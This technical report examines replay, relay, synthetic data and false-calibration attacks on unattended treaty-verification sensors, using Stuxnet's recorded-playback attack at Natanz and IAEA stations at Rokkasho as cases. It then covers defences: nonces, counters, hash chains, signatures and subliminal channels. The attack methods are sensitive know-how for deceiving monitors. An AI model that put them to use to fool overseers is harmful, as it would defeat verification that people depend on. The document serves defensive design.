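# Replay of recorded normal sensor readings as an attack on unattended monitoring

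## Unattended monitoring and where recorded data can enter it

A replay attack on monitoring presents genuine sensor readings from an earlier, normal period as if they were current, so whoever relies on the sensors sees routine operation while something else happens. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz while the control room showed recorded normal values. A state that has accepted treaty sensors on its territory could use the same method to deceive the people who read them. In this report, the host is that state or the operator of the site where the sensors are installed, and the inspectorate is the body that relies on the sensor data to judge whether the host is keeping an agreement.

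Much of an inspectorate's data comes from unattended stations, which record at a site for weeks or months with no inspector present. A station may use a camera, a radiation detector, a seismometer or a pressure gauge on a tank, along with electronics that store and send the readings. In 2016, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, had about 160 such systems with 700 detectors and sensors in more than 40 countries, according to its *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*. Nuclear test bans rely on similar equipment. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes an international network of 300 sensor stations that detect acoustic waves and airborne particles from nuclear tests.

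### Why inspectorates rely on unattended stations

Refuelling a light water reactor can take weeks, which is longer than inspectors can practically stay, and parts of a nuclear plant are too radioactive for people to enter. Visits also burden the host, which has to take staff off their normal work to escort inspectors, as Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008) point out in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*. Sometimes inspectors cannot get in. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), unattended equipment played a vital part in keeping track of nuclear material where inspectors' access was restricted, particularly in Ukraine. The same report puts the availability of cameras, detectors and electronic seals above 99.9 per cent for the year to June 2025, but this figure only reflects equipment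 failures and doesn't show whether the readings were true.

The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan relies heavily on unattended monitoring. The plant separates plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel and has a design capacity of 800 tonnes a year. The IAEA counts more than 20 purpose-built monitoring systems there, with hundreds of neutron and gamma detectors. These systems send data in real time over a dedicated network to an inspection centre at the plant. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, report more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems, apparently because they count more finely. One system, which tracks plutonium-bearing powder through the plant's glove boxes, has 142 neutron detectors. Ehinger and Johnson attribute the reliance on unattended equipment to the plant's distance from the IAEA's headquarters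 in Vienna, since inspectors could do more of the work in person at a plant within easy reach.

### What the host can do that a network intruder cannot

At an unattended station, one end of the connection is inside the attacker's building, whereas the usual assumption in ordinary network security is that both ends are honest and the attacker is somewhere between them. The host supplies the electricity, owns the walls the cables run through, and is alone with the equipment for most of the year. Tolk and colleagues report that when the IAEA commissions a vulnerability study of new equipment, the assumed adversary is the facility operator with the support of the host nation, an insider they call "extremely formidable". The host could also alter equipment before installation if it gained access during shipment or storage.

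Long unattended periods also help the host. One battery-powered neutron detector that the IAEA mounts on spent-fuel casks stores data for up to eight weeks without service. In that time, a host can study how an instrument behaves and collect a library of normal readings. A host that shares an instrument with the inspectorate may get such readings through the sharing arrangement, although the inspectorate normally withholds its own data until the host has declared its activities.

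The host also knows its site better than any visitor, including when the next canister will move and what a quiet night looks like, and it writes the declarations that the inspectorate compares with the readings. It can therefore choose false data that agree with its own account. Most importantly, it controls the thing the sensor measures, unlike someone who breaks into a network from outside.

An honest host may also fear that the equipment gathers more than the agreement allows, or that a fault will look like cheating. Tolk and colleagues note that errors in unprotected data can put a legitimate operator under needless suspicion. The Sandia National Laboratories paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* treats host and inspectorate as "mutually distrusting (and presumed deceitful)", and looks for a scheme in which each party needs to trust only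 the part it contributed.

### Replay, synthetic data and relay at a vault

Rokkasho has a store for finished canisters of mixed oxide, a powder of plutonium and uranium oxides. Neutron detectors monitor its entrance hatch, its personnel door and the spot where the transfer cart unloads, and cameras cover the storage pits. A simpler, hypothetical vault with a single neutron counter beside its hatch is enough to show how the forms of deception differ. Plutonium emits neutrons, so the counter records a low, steady background and a sharp peak whenever a canister passes. If the host removed a canister it has not declared, an accurate record would contain a peak.

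In a replay, the host presents the previous Tuesday's quiet record as that night's. The counts are real measurements, made by the approved counter at the right hatch and from the right vault, and only the date is false. The record lacks freshness, the property that a reading was made after a known moment.

Synthetic data are readings that the host computes to look normal instead of recording them from a sensor. Radioactive decay is random, so real counts vary by roughly the square root of their average. If the average is 100 counts a minute, about two thirds of readings fall between 90 and 110. A convincing forgery has to reproduce this variation and the site's daily patterns. Because it need not repeat earlier data, a search for duplicates will miss it. Its weakness is that the host's model of the counter may be wrong in ways the host has not noticed.

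Relay becomes attractive to the host once the inspectorate sends live challenges as well as collecting records. Suppose the inspectorate sends the counter a random number and requires a reply containing both that number and the current count. No old recording can contain the number. But the host may have moved the genuine counter to a quiet room, and can pass the number to it there and send back its answer. The reply is then a new, real measurement by the approved device, but taken in the wrong place.

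A host can also falsify a measurement without tampering with the counter or its data, by shielding the canister as it goes out. Ehinger and Johnson list six underwater cameras in the fuel-unloading bays at Rokkasho, installed partly to confirm that nobody is shielding the radiation detectors. Elsewhere in the plant, cameras track waste canisters and crates to prevent the host from presenting the same one for measurement twice, which would replay the object while producing new data.

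A station therefore has to establish four things:

- The right device: the readings come from the instrument that the inspectorate approved, in the condition in which it approved it.
- The right place: that instrument is still where the inspectorate installed it.
- The right time: the instrument made the reading when the record indicates, and not last week.
- The real object: the thing in front of the instrument is the thing the agreement concerns, with nothing standing in for it or hiding it.

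Most single checks cover only one or two of these entry points. Slides by Sandia National Laboratories (2014) on test-ban stations describe combining digital signatures, a locked vault or cabinet with an intrusion switch whose status is sent with the data, and a comparison of each station's signals with those of the rest of the network. The comparison is possible because many stations detect the same earthquake, so it isn't available for a lone counter at a vault hatch.

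### The path of a reading

A reading passes through several people and devices between the vault and an inspector's screen. The sensing element turns neutrons into electrical pulses, and an analogue cable carries them to a digitiser, which turns them into numbers. A signing module then adds data authentication, a cryptographic mark showing which device produced the data and that nobody has changed it since. The numbers go into storage and then to the inspectorate, where software helps an inspector find anything unusual. False data can enter at each of these points, and how it looks to the inspectorate depends on where it enters.

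| Entry point | What the host might do | What the inspectorate would see | What is in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing measured | Shield it, swap in a stand-in, or present one item twice | Current, correctly signed readings of the wrong thing | Real object |
| Sensing element | Alter, replace or move the detector | Plausible current readings with valid signatures, perhaps with a shift in background or calibration | Right device, right place, real object |
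| Analogue cable | Feed in a recorded or computed signal | Normal readings that the station's own electronics have digitised, dated and signed; perhaps a short break at the switch-over | Right time for replay; right device for synthetic data |
| Digitiser | Change its settings or clock, or make it pass on old samples | Normal values with valid signatures and believable dates | Right device, right time |
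| Signing module | Obtain the secret key, or get the module to sign chosen data | Any data the host likes, with valid signatures | Right device, right place, right time |
| Storage | Put old signed records in place of new ones, or delete records | Valid signatures on old data; gaps or repeats if the station numbers its records | Right time |
| Transmission | Resend, delay or block messages, or relay live questions to a genuine device elsewhere | Late, missing or repeated messages; under relay, prompt and correct answers | Right time; right place under relay |
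| Review software | Alter the program or the patterns it treats as normal | A clean summary, while the stored data may still contain the event | All four, as far as the inspector can tell |

Once data leave the signing module, a host without the key can only send old signed data, hold data back, or relay to a device that does have a key. False data that enter before the module are signed like any other data. Tolk and colleagues therefore advise signing as close to the sensor as possible. They describe a facility that was not designed this way, where long, unprotected cables ran from the sensors to the digitising electronics. When the flaw was discovered, the facility had to fit several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit with sealed junction boxes, which cost far more than it would have during construction. Properly signed data need much less protection. In at least one installation,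 they cross the host country's own network and are stored on its computers.

The module itself then needs protection. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) outlines an arms-control monitor that signs all data at the source, includes an increasing counter in every message, and sits in an enclosure that destroys the private key when it detects tampering.

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* claims "a complete technical solution", but it assumes that a sound data acquisition system exists and that deception can only involve forging, modifying or retransmitting the data. The claim may well be fair for that problem. However, these assumptions exclude every row of the table from the thing measured to the digitiser, which are the rows where a host's physical access matters most.

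Time stamps have a similar limit, because they show when data reached the clock but not how old the data were. In the glove-box system at Rokkasho, 30 hubs gather the detectors' signals and send them round a fibre-optic loop to one computer, which adds the time stamp. Old counts inserted at a hub or on the loop would get a current time stamp unless something else protected that part of the system.

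Errors can enter even before a gauge takes a reading. Instruments at Rokkasho measure the level in a tank from the pressure of air bubbling through tubes dipped in the liquid. Ehinger and Johnson report that during commissioning, sheaths around the tubes in one of the most important tanks trapped the air, and the gauges gave wrong pressures until the operator cut the sheaths away. The fault was accidental and lay outside the gauges, so a signature on those readings would still have been valid.

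The inspectorate is most vulnerable to false data where the host owns the sensor. At Rokkasho, it has its own authenticated pressure instruments on the 12 most important process vessels. For 80 others, it takes a copy of the signal from the operator's transducers, so the host owns the first part of the signal path. The inspectorate's safeguard there is software that checks whether the volume that left one vessel arrived in the next, which means a false record has to agree with those of neighbouring vessels. At an older German plant in Karlsruhe, inspectors noted readings from strip-chart recorders on 25 tanks, and Ehinger and Johnson judge that the operator would have needed great effort to falsify several charts consistently by hand. A computer model of the plant could now do much of that work.

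Sharing instruments was meant to save money, and an international expert forum had recommended it for large reprocessing plants where space and budgets were tight. But most of the systems at Rokkasho were designed with few or no authentication features, and adding them later raised the cost significantly. The inspectors gave up on sharing one waste-drum scanner because they could not justify the expense of authenticating it. Ehinger and Johnson concluded that the operator, the state and the IAEA should each have independent instruments wherever possible.

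The last row of the table is becoming more important as inspectors rely on software to review more of the recordings. Software at Rokkasho already compares events in the data with reference patterns and raises an alarm when they differ. The IAEA has authorised deep-learning review of surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada, which saves inspectors substantial time. Fewer people therefore look at the raw record, so an altered program or a badly chosen reference pattern could hide an event that the sensors had recorded correctly.

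## What Stuxnet recorded and played back at Natanz

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed, which separates the lighter, fissile uranium from the heavier kind. At Natanz, Iran connected them in 15-stage cascades of 164 machines. An early version of Stuxnet, which existed by November 2007, attacked these cascades by closing valves so that pressure would build up inside the centrifuges. Versions from 2009 and 2010 changed the speed of the rotors instead. The famous 21-second recording of sensor readings was part of the valve attack, although many accounts attribute it to the rotor attack.

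Analysts reconstructed both attacks mainly by reverse-engineering the malware's code. The code is good evidence of what the attackers designed Stuxnet to do, but much weaker evidence of what happened in the plant or what the operators saw on a particular day.

### The valve attack and its 21-second loop

Iran's centrifuges were an old and unreliable model, the IR-1, so the plant had a protection system that kept a cascade running when individual machines failed. If a centrifuge began to vibrate dangerously, the system isolated it from the rest by closing its three fast-acting valves. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a study based on Stuxnet's code and photographs of the plant, describes a control-room screen with a green dot for each running centrifuge and a grey dot for each isolated one. Grey dots were common enough to appear in official press photographs from 2008.

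The early Stuxnet took over the industrial controllers that ran this system. These are small computers that read gauges and operate valves, and each one handled up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The most detailed timings come from McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, a report that the security company Symantec published in 2013. They found that the malware went through a fixed sequence:

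| Step | Duration | In the cascades | What the plant's own control program received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | About 30 days | Normal enrichment | True readings |
| Record | 21 seconds | Normal enrichment | True readings, while the malware copied them |
| Close valves and wait for pressure | Up to about two hours | Valves on 110 of 164 centrifuges shut; pressure should rise | The recording |
| Open other valves | About three minutes | Most of the auxiliary valves open | The recording |
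| Hold | About seven minutes | The malware blocks any change to the valves | The recording |
| Reset | Brief | Control returns to the plant and the wait begins again | True readings |

Stuxnet ended the wait only after one cascade had run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297 days. Most pressures also had to be in the expected range, and the auxiliary valves had to stay unchanged through 300 successive checks. The attackers presumably wanted to be sure their recording would pass for routine operation.

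The recording consisted of 21 snapshots of the controller's input signals, such as pressures and valve positions, taken at one-second intervals. During the attack, the plant's control program kept running, but the malware fed it the recording and stopped its commands from reaching the valves. The operators' screens therefore showed the correct output of a working program with false inputs. Langner points out that any alarm routines in the software would have received the same false inputs and so would have detected nothing abnormal.

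Meanwhile, gas continued to enter at the feed stage, where the malware left the valves on all 24 centrifuges open. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), published by the Institute for Science and International Security, counts 330 closed valves, three for each of the 110 isolated centrifuges. That left 54 centrifuges to take the incoming gas. According to the paper, a fivefold rise in pressure is enough to bring the gas near the point where it solidifies on the rotor wall and unbalances the rotor. The malware moved to its next step when the pressure near the feed stage exceeded five times its expected value, or after 2 hours and 3 minutes.

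Over two hours, the 21-second recording would repeat about 343 times, or closer to 380 if the attack ran to its full time limit and through the ten minutes that followed. Real gauges fluctuate a little, so a program that looked for exact repetition could have found it within a minute. An operator glancing at a steady process would have been much less likely to notice.

Some of the false values came from outside this loop. McDonald and colleagues describe how the malware separately measured normal pressure at the start of the attack and obtained a low reading by briefly opening valves in one cascade, saving both for later playback. If it failed to get the normal pressure, it used preset values from its own code, which would have been very crude synthetic data.

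Symantec's analysts established all this from an old sample with the working code, which had been in a public malware-scanning service since 2007. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* of 2011 had described the same attack, but it relied on later versions that lacked a necessary function, and it concluded that the code was unfinished. The Langner Group found that the new results basically matched its own, except on the auxiliary valves. The 21-second recording is therefore about as well established as code analysis can make it.

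### A false calibration beneath the recording

If Langner's analysis of the plant is right, the recording alone could not have been enough for the attack to work. Each stage had an exhaust valve to release excess pressure, operated by its own small pressure controller. That controller took its reading directly from the gauge, whereas the malware played its recording to the main controller further up. As the pressure rose, the small controllers would have opened the valves and let the gas out.

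Langner infers that the attackers dealt with this by giving the pressure sensors a false calibration. A pressure sensor produces an electrical signal, and its calibration maps each signal level to a pressure. With the calibration overwritten, the controller would interpret any signal as normal pressure and so keep the exhaust valve shut. The sensors where gas entered and left the cascade also needed false calibrations, since their readings would otherwise have triggered an alarm.

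Langner's explanation that false calibration kept the relief valves shut is less certain than the recording, and he presents it as an assumption "with some uncertainty left". Direct commands could also have kept them closed. The inference also depends on what the auxiliary valves were for. McDonald and colleagues took them to control the flow of gas into and out of the stages. The Langner Group identified the first fifteen as relief valves, using footage of a control-room screen on which arrows point from the centrifuges to a separate collecting pipe. The Institute for Science and International Security also thought that most of them probably served the line for emptying a cascade in an emergency. Their identification as relief valves is therefore fairly well supported.

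For an inspectorate, a false calibration is a different problem from replay, because the gauge is responding to the gas at that moment and only the conversion from signal to pressure is wrong. As with the sheathed tubes at Rokkasho, a signature on the reading would still be valid, and requiring the reading to include a new random number would still produce a current but false reading. To find the fault, someone would have to apply a known pressure to the gauge or measure the same gas with another instrument.

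An attacker can also falsify results after the sensor readings have arrived intact. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, relays an analysis of sabotage software used against Iran years before Stuxnet. The software altered the results of high-precision calculations and physical simulations. The same kind of attack could falsify an inspectorate's calculations of how much nuclear material a site holds.

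### The dispute over the rotor-speed version

The later versions of Stuxnet attacked the controllers that set the speed of the centrifuge motors. An IR-1 centrifuge normally spins at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. After monitoring the motors for roughly 13 days, the malware set their speed to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it set the speed to 120 and then back to normal, which took 50 minutes. Both changes stressed the rotors, which can break when they spin too fast or when they pass through the speeds at which they vibrate most.

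Symantec's dossier reports that Stuxnet recorded the motors' normal operating frequencies and played them back during the attack to WinCC, the Siemens software for monitoring a plant. According to the dossier, the playback happened on a Windows computer, where Stuxnet had replaced a software library that carried messages between the computer and the controllers. The replacement library passed on the recorded frequencies instead of the real ones.

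Langner rejects the idea that the rotor attack recorded and replayed anything, and calls it the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. He bases this on the code inside the controllers. The component that recorded input signals belonged only to the valve attack, and for technical reasons it would not have worked on the smaller controllers that ran the motors. The malware suspended the normal control program, whose tasks included fetching the current speeds from the motor drives and storing them in the controller's memory, where the monitoring software read them. Once the program stopped, the memory kept the last values from before the attack. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so an operator would have expected the number on the screen to stay the same.

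The two accounts overlap. Symantec also found that the malware halted the original control code while it changed the speeds, which alone could explain an unchanged display. Langner's argument is mostly about the controllers and does not directly exclude a playback in the Windows library, so both could have happened. But Langner's account is better supported, because he sets out a complete mechanism, while Symantec gives the playback only a few sentences and does not trace how the recorded frequencies reached the screen. The control rooms may not have had a WinCC display at all, since Langner could not find WinCC in any of the footage from them.

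A counter can expose old values left in memory more easily than old values played back, which matters when designing a station. If the normal program has to increase the counter on every cycle, the counter stops when the program halts. A playback can copy the counter along with the readings, so it is detected only if something further along keeps a record of the numbers already received.

Writers still merge the two attacks. For example, *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of faults and attacks in computer-controlled physical systems, says that Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of rotor speeds and replayed them while it drove the rotors to destruction. It also argues that only a monitor with physical access to the motors, such as one that measured vibration, could have noticed the difference. Langner agrees that staff could have heard a whole cascade slow down and speed up if they had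 taken off their ear protection. But the survey's claim is somewhat too strong, because he also thinks that experienced engineers would sooner or later have found the suspended program with ordinary diagnostic tools, and that the infected monitoring computer sent the controllers conspicuous messages every five seconds. The survey is right that anyone who looked only at the displayed speeds could not have noticed the difference.

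### What remains unknown about the damage

Nobody outside the operation has established how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so the number of centrifuges it broke cannot be calculated from its code. McDonald and colleagues say it is unknown whether the valve attack succeeded. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the attack could have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or about 18 per cent, if those in the feed stage survived. Up to 20 per cent of centrifuges did crash in the plant's first phase of operation, but the institute noted that incompetent operation could have caused as many crashes.

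Evidence on the rotor attack is also indirect. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred from inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not confirm that the plant used the makes of motor drive that the malware searched for. A faulty batch of centrifuges was another possibility. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, admitted only that software had caused problems for a limited number of machines.

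Later assessments of the damage differed. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) stated without qualification that the malware had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges. At the end of 2010, the Langner Group had expected the number to be much higher, but by 2013 Langner called the outcome unclear and said the problems might have had a completely different cause. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argued that the attack may even have benefited Iran on balance. The caution seems right, given how often these centrifuges broke anyway. The account of the playback does not depend on how many machines were lost, because it is based on the code.

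### When the owner of the site is the suspect

These reports describe an attempt to deceive a plant's operators. They don't show that false readings reached the IAEA. Its inspectors could hardly have relied on the affected equipment because, according to Albright and colleagues, Iran never let them see the control equipment closely enough to learn which controllers it used.

Natanz also differs from a treaty site in who had reason to look for tampering. Its owner was the victim of an outsider, and had both the motive and the right to open every cabinet and question every reading. Under a treaty the owner is the suspect, and the inspectors, who do have a motive to look, are visitors with limited access.

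Such a host could avoid most of the work that made Stuxnet expensive. Symantec guessed that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, with a copy of the control equipment to test on. Langner argues that the testing must have involved a working cascade with real uranium hexafluoride, but the host already has the real plant. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012), a control theory paper, explains that an attacker needs no model of the process to record data and play them back, although it may need one to keep a simultaneous physical attack hidden. The attacker can replay data only on channels it has already recorded, so an inspectorate gains a great deal from one sensor whose signal the host cannot reach.

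The short loop is a poor guide to what a host would do. With eight weeks of recordings to choose from, the host of the plutonium vault could present a complete quiet night, with the right temperature and staff rota, and no repetition within it. The host could also arrange a quiet night to record, while Stuxnet had to wait for one. If something went wrong, the host could stop and report an equipment fault, but Stuxnet's makers could not call it off once it was in the controllers.

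An inspectorate also cannot count on the consequences to reveal the deception. Stuxnet was meant to break machines, and broken machines eventually make people look for a cause, but removing a canister from a vault breaks nothing. Workers in the building might see or hear the removal, but they are the host's employees, so the inspectorate cannot rely on them to report it.

The effect of inserting false data early does carry over to treaty stations. At Natanz, a single false input reached the control program, the alarms and the screens, so their agreement was no evidence that the readings were real. The same would be true of a treaty station whose software checks all take their data from one digitiser. Langner stresses that at this level Stuxnet used legitimate features of the controllers, not programming errors, so security updates would not have stopped it. If a station's calibration settings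 can be changed during normal maintenance, those settings need as much protection as the readings.

Two hours of false data in a cycle of about 30 days is roughly 0.3 per cent of the record, and the rest is genuine. An inspector who checked a few randomly chosen hours would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

A true reading from a second source helps only if somebody can recognise it as abnormal. The rotor attack did not interfere with the protection system, so a centrifuge that broke would still have turned grey on the operators' screen, but the operators had been seeing grey dots for years.

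## Proving that a reading is new: nonces, counters and signatures

A digital signature identifies the device and exposes any later change, but it does not show when the device produced the record. If the neutron counter at the plutonium vault signed its counts on a normal day, the signature will still be valid months later. Gustavus Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1987), therefore expected authentication to let the receiver confirm that the source is correct, that the text is unaltered, and that nobody has repeated or delayed the message.

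To prove that a reading is new, the station has to sign it together with something that ties it to a moment. A counter, a clock and a random number from the inspectorate each provide part of this proof.

### Counters and clocks

The simplest addition is a counter that goes up by one with each record. Because the signature covers the counter's value, the host cannot renumber an old record. An inspectorate that has just received record 5,000 will reject record 4,200 as a repeat, and will notice a gap if record 5,002 comes next. The US Department of Energy's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation Technologies* (1993) describes an early system that signed a frame count and an alarm status with every message. The receiving software checked that no earlier frame had replaced the current one.

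A counter does not reveal delay. The host controls the line, so it could report a day-long communications fault and then pass on every record 24 hours late, with the numbers still in sequence. If it then removed a canister, the record with the peak would not be due at the inspectorate until the next day. A fire at the station before then would explain why the record never arrived.

If the station also signs the time, the inspectorate can recognise a late record, provided the clock is right. Ordinary drift is too small to help a host, since a quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million gains or loses only about two and a half minutes in 90 days. Deliberate changes are more serious. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), an older manual, requires a reliable time stamp on all data and suggests trustworthy clocks or a trusted time-stamping service. It also lists the time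 of day among the settings that staff can change remotely. Anyone who could forge a command to change the time could give the data any date, so the station has to authenticate such commands and should keep a signed log of every change to the clock.

### Challenge-response with a nonce

A nonce is a random number that the inspectorate sends only once and the station has to sign together with the reading, so an old reply will not do. This kind of check is a challenge-response, and it works even if the station's clock is wrong. With the counter and clock included, the exchange runs as follows:

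1. The inspectorate draws a random number N, notes the time T₀ on its own clock and sends N to the station.
2. The station takes a reading x, adds one to its counter c and reads its clock t.
3. The station computes the signature s = Sign(ID, N, c, t, x) with its private key, where ID is the station's identifier. It sends back all five values and s.
4. The inspectorate notes the arrival time T₁. It accepts the reading only if s is valid for exactly those values, N is the number it has just sent, c is one higher than in the last record, and t lies between T₀ and T₁, allowing for clock error.

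If the reply arrives two seconds after the question, the station must have signed it within those two seconds. But the reading itself may be older unless the station measures after the nonce arrives, as in step 2. Many stations would instead reply with an hour of stored counts, and the nonce would then show only that the station had just assembled the package. To date the counts themselves, the station can include the most recent nonce in each record when it creates the record. Each count then contains the nonce from the previous poll and reaches the inspectorate under a signature that contains the nonce from the next poll.

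*Authentication Without Secrets* (Pierson and Robertson, 2015) describes a different form of challenge-response, in which the verifier encrypts a random number with the other party's public key and that party proves its identity by decrypting it. This shows that the holder of the private key is answering, but it doesn't bind any reading to the answer, so a monitoring station needs the signed form.

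The nonce also has to be unpredictable. If the inspectorate numbered its questions in sequence, no number would repeat, but the host could ask the station tomorrow's question early, while the readings were normal, and save the answer to replay later.

### How long the nonce has to be

Suppose that an inspectorate uses 16-bit nonces, polls the station every hour for a year, and relies on the nonce alone. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible nonces and 8,760 polls. Some nonces will come up more than once, so the expected share of all nonces that a recorder has seen by the end of the year is

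1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^8,760 ≈ 12.5%,

or about 8,200 different numbers with their signed answers. In the second year, the host would already hold a valid answer to one question in eight, which means about three a day. It could not choose when these occurred, but it could wait for one. If it had to deceive eight polls in a row to cover a whole night, its chance would fall to about 1 in 17 million. A removal that fitted between two polls, with one awkward question in the middle, would need only a single match.

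The inspectorate could keep a list of used nonces and never repeat one, although at one an hour it would run out after seven and a half years. The list would not help if the host could send the station nonces of its own. At one a second, the host could collect answers to all 65,536 nonces in just over 18 hours, all recorded while nothing was happening.

A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A year of hourly polling would use roughly 3 parts in 10³⁵ of them, and a billion questions a second for a century would use about 1 part in 10²⁰. A 128-bit nonce adds only 14 bytes to each message compared with a 16-bit one, so there is little reason to use the shorter one. The signed counter is still useful because an old answer would contain an old counter value even if its nonce happened to match.

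### Stations that are offline for months

The IAEA typically tests an unattended system for 90 days before installing it, to match the usual interval between inspectors' visits, according to Haddal, DeLand and colleagues in *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* (2017). A station with no data link cannot receive a nonce between visits. An inspector can enter one before leaving and collect the records on returning, which shows that the station signed them all between the two visits. But the records' dates within those 90 days depend entirely on the station's clock.

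A chain of hashes fixes the order of the records. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and in practice nobody can find two different inputs that give the same value. The station calculates a hash for each record from the previous hash and the new data:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, cᵢ, tᵢ, xᵢ).

In a hash chain, changing or removing record 1,000 changes every hash from there on, so one signature on the latest hash protects the whole history. But the chain doesn't prove when the records were made, and a host that obtained the signing key could recalculate 90 days of it within seconds. To prevent this, someone else has to hold part of the chain.

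Depositing the station's latest hash off-site each day prevents the host from later altering the data it covers undetected, even with the key. The station shows the hash, usually 32 bytes, and the host sends it to the inspectorate or a third party, or prints it in a newspaper. The hash does not disclose the readings, so a host that refuses to release data during the period might still agree to send it. The deposit proves that the data existed before a certain date, but they may already have been false, and the host may have prepared them weeks earlier.

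A public random value sets the opposite limit. Several services publish new random numbers at least every minute, and nobody can know them in advance. When someone enters today's number into the station and the station adds it to the chain, every later hash depends on it, so the station must have calculated those hashes after the number was published. The host can safely enter the number, because an old one would only prove an earlier date and the inspectorate would notice the discrepancy. On its own, the number does not show how long afterwards the station made the records. It also dates only the hashes, so an old count copied into a new record would pass.

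With a public value at noon on Monday and a deposit at noon on Tuesday, the records in between must have been created in those 24 hours. A host with a stolen key can still use a computer to invent a day's data easily in that time. But it has to commit to a version before it knows what the inspectors will ask or what other evidence will turn up.

Someone may also break into an offline station and try to rewrite its stored readings. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, propose replacing each digit of a reading with another according to a random table, which the station uses once and then erases. The host usually knows the true readings, but knowing a digit reveals only one entry in the erased table. To change a decimal digit to a particular value, the host would have to guess, with a 1 in 9 chance of success.

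This method needs little storage. For hexadecimal digits, each table takes 8 bytes, so a four-digit reading every minute for 90 days needs about 4 megabytes of tables. Protection is weaker when the host alters only one digit, and the method would then need a further check on the data. A less demanding way to get similar protection is to replace the authentication key after each record with its own hash and erase the old key. A thief who takes the current key cannot reverse the hash to find earlier ones. With either method, the device must actually erase what it has used, and readings made after the break-in remain at risk.

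### Simmons's seismic station and the choice of keys

In the late 1970s, governments were negotiating further limits on underground nuclear tests. Sandia National Laboratories took less than 18 months to build an unattended seismic observatory for use inside another country, according to its *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989). Simmons worked at Sandia on how both sides could trust the data from such a station. The inspectorate had to be certain that the host, the state with the station on its territory, had not forged the data. The host had to be able to read every message to confirm that the station was reporting only ground movements. The term "host" comes from this problem.

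Encrypting the data with a secret key would have satisfied only the inspectorate. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains why a shared key cannot fully satisfy both the inspectorate and the host. The same key both creates and checks an authentication code, so a host that can check a message can also forge one. The inspectorate could hand over the key after each message had gone out, but until then the host would have to trust that the message contained nothing improper. With a public-key signature, the station keeps a private key for signing and the host receives a public key that can only check signatures. The host can then inspect each message before letting it leave the country.

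Simmons gives an example with a 48-bit message. The station adds 16 zeros and encrypts all 64 bits with its private key. Anyone with the public key can decrypt the result, read the message and see the zeros. A forger without the private key has to guess a 64-bit number that decrypts to something ending in 16 zeros. Only 2⁴⁸ of the 2⁶⁴ possible numbers do, so a guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of working. Modern signatures are much longer, and the chance of guessing one is negligible.

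The choice also matters in a dispute, because an inspectorate that shares a key with its station could have written the data itself. A host accused of cheating can claim that it did, and a third party cannot tell who is right. A public-key signature settles this only if nobody kept a copy of the private key, and the host will suspect that whoever built the station kept one. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons proposes joining two or more authentication systems, each contributed by a different party. A forger would then need the cooperation of all the parties, so an outside arbiter could accept the data as genuine.

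Coram, Hymel and colleagues point out in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (2014) that shared keys need much less computation than public-key signatures, which matters for a device that must run on a battery for years. Shared keys also allow simpler electronics, which an inspectorate that distrusts the manufacturer can more easily examine for hidden features. But the difference in power use is shrinking. In 2019, Brotz reported that Sandia had built a fast, low-power processor for elliptic-curve signatures, a public-key method that needs less computation than older ones. Public-key signatures are therefore the better choice for a new station whose host wants to check the data.

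### Hidden messages in the signatures

Public-key signatures created a new risk for the host, because a valid signature can contain a secret message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery to a plan that the United States considered in 1978. The plan would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union needed signatures that it could verify and the United States could not forge. Ten hidden bits in such signatures would have been enough to identify a single silo, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

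In the simplest case, two different encrypted messages decrypt to the same reading. The station signals 0 by sending one and 1 by sending the other. The host decrypts the message it receives, finds the correct reading, and cannot tell that the station could have sent a different message.

The same thing is possible in a signature scheme by Taher ElGamal, which Simmons analysed. Here p is a large prime and g a suitable public number, and the station's private key is u. To sign a message m, the station picks a new random number r, calculates a = gʳ mod p, and finds b such that

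m = ua + rb (mod p − 1).

The signature is the pair (a, b). Someone who doesn't know u cannot recover r, but someone who does can solve the equation for it:

r = (m − ua)b⁻¹ (mod p − 1).

A dishonest station can therefore use a secret message in place of the random r, and anyone checking the signature sees nothing unusual. In this scheme, the recipient of the secret message must have the station's private key and so could forge its data. If this became known, the signatures would lose their value as evidence.

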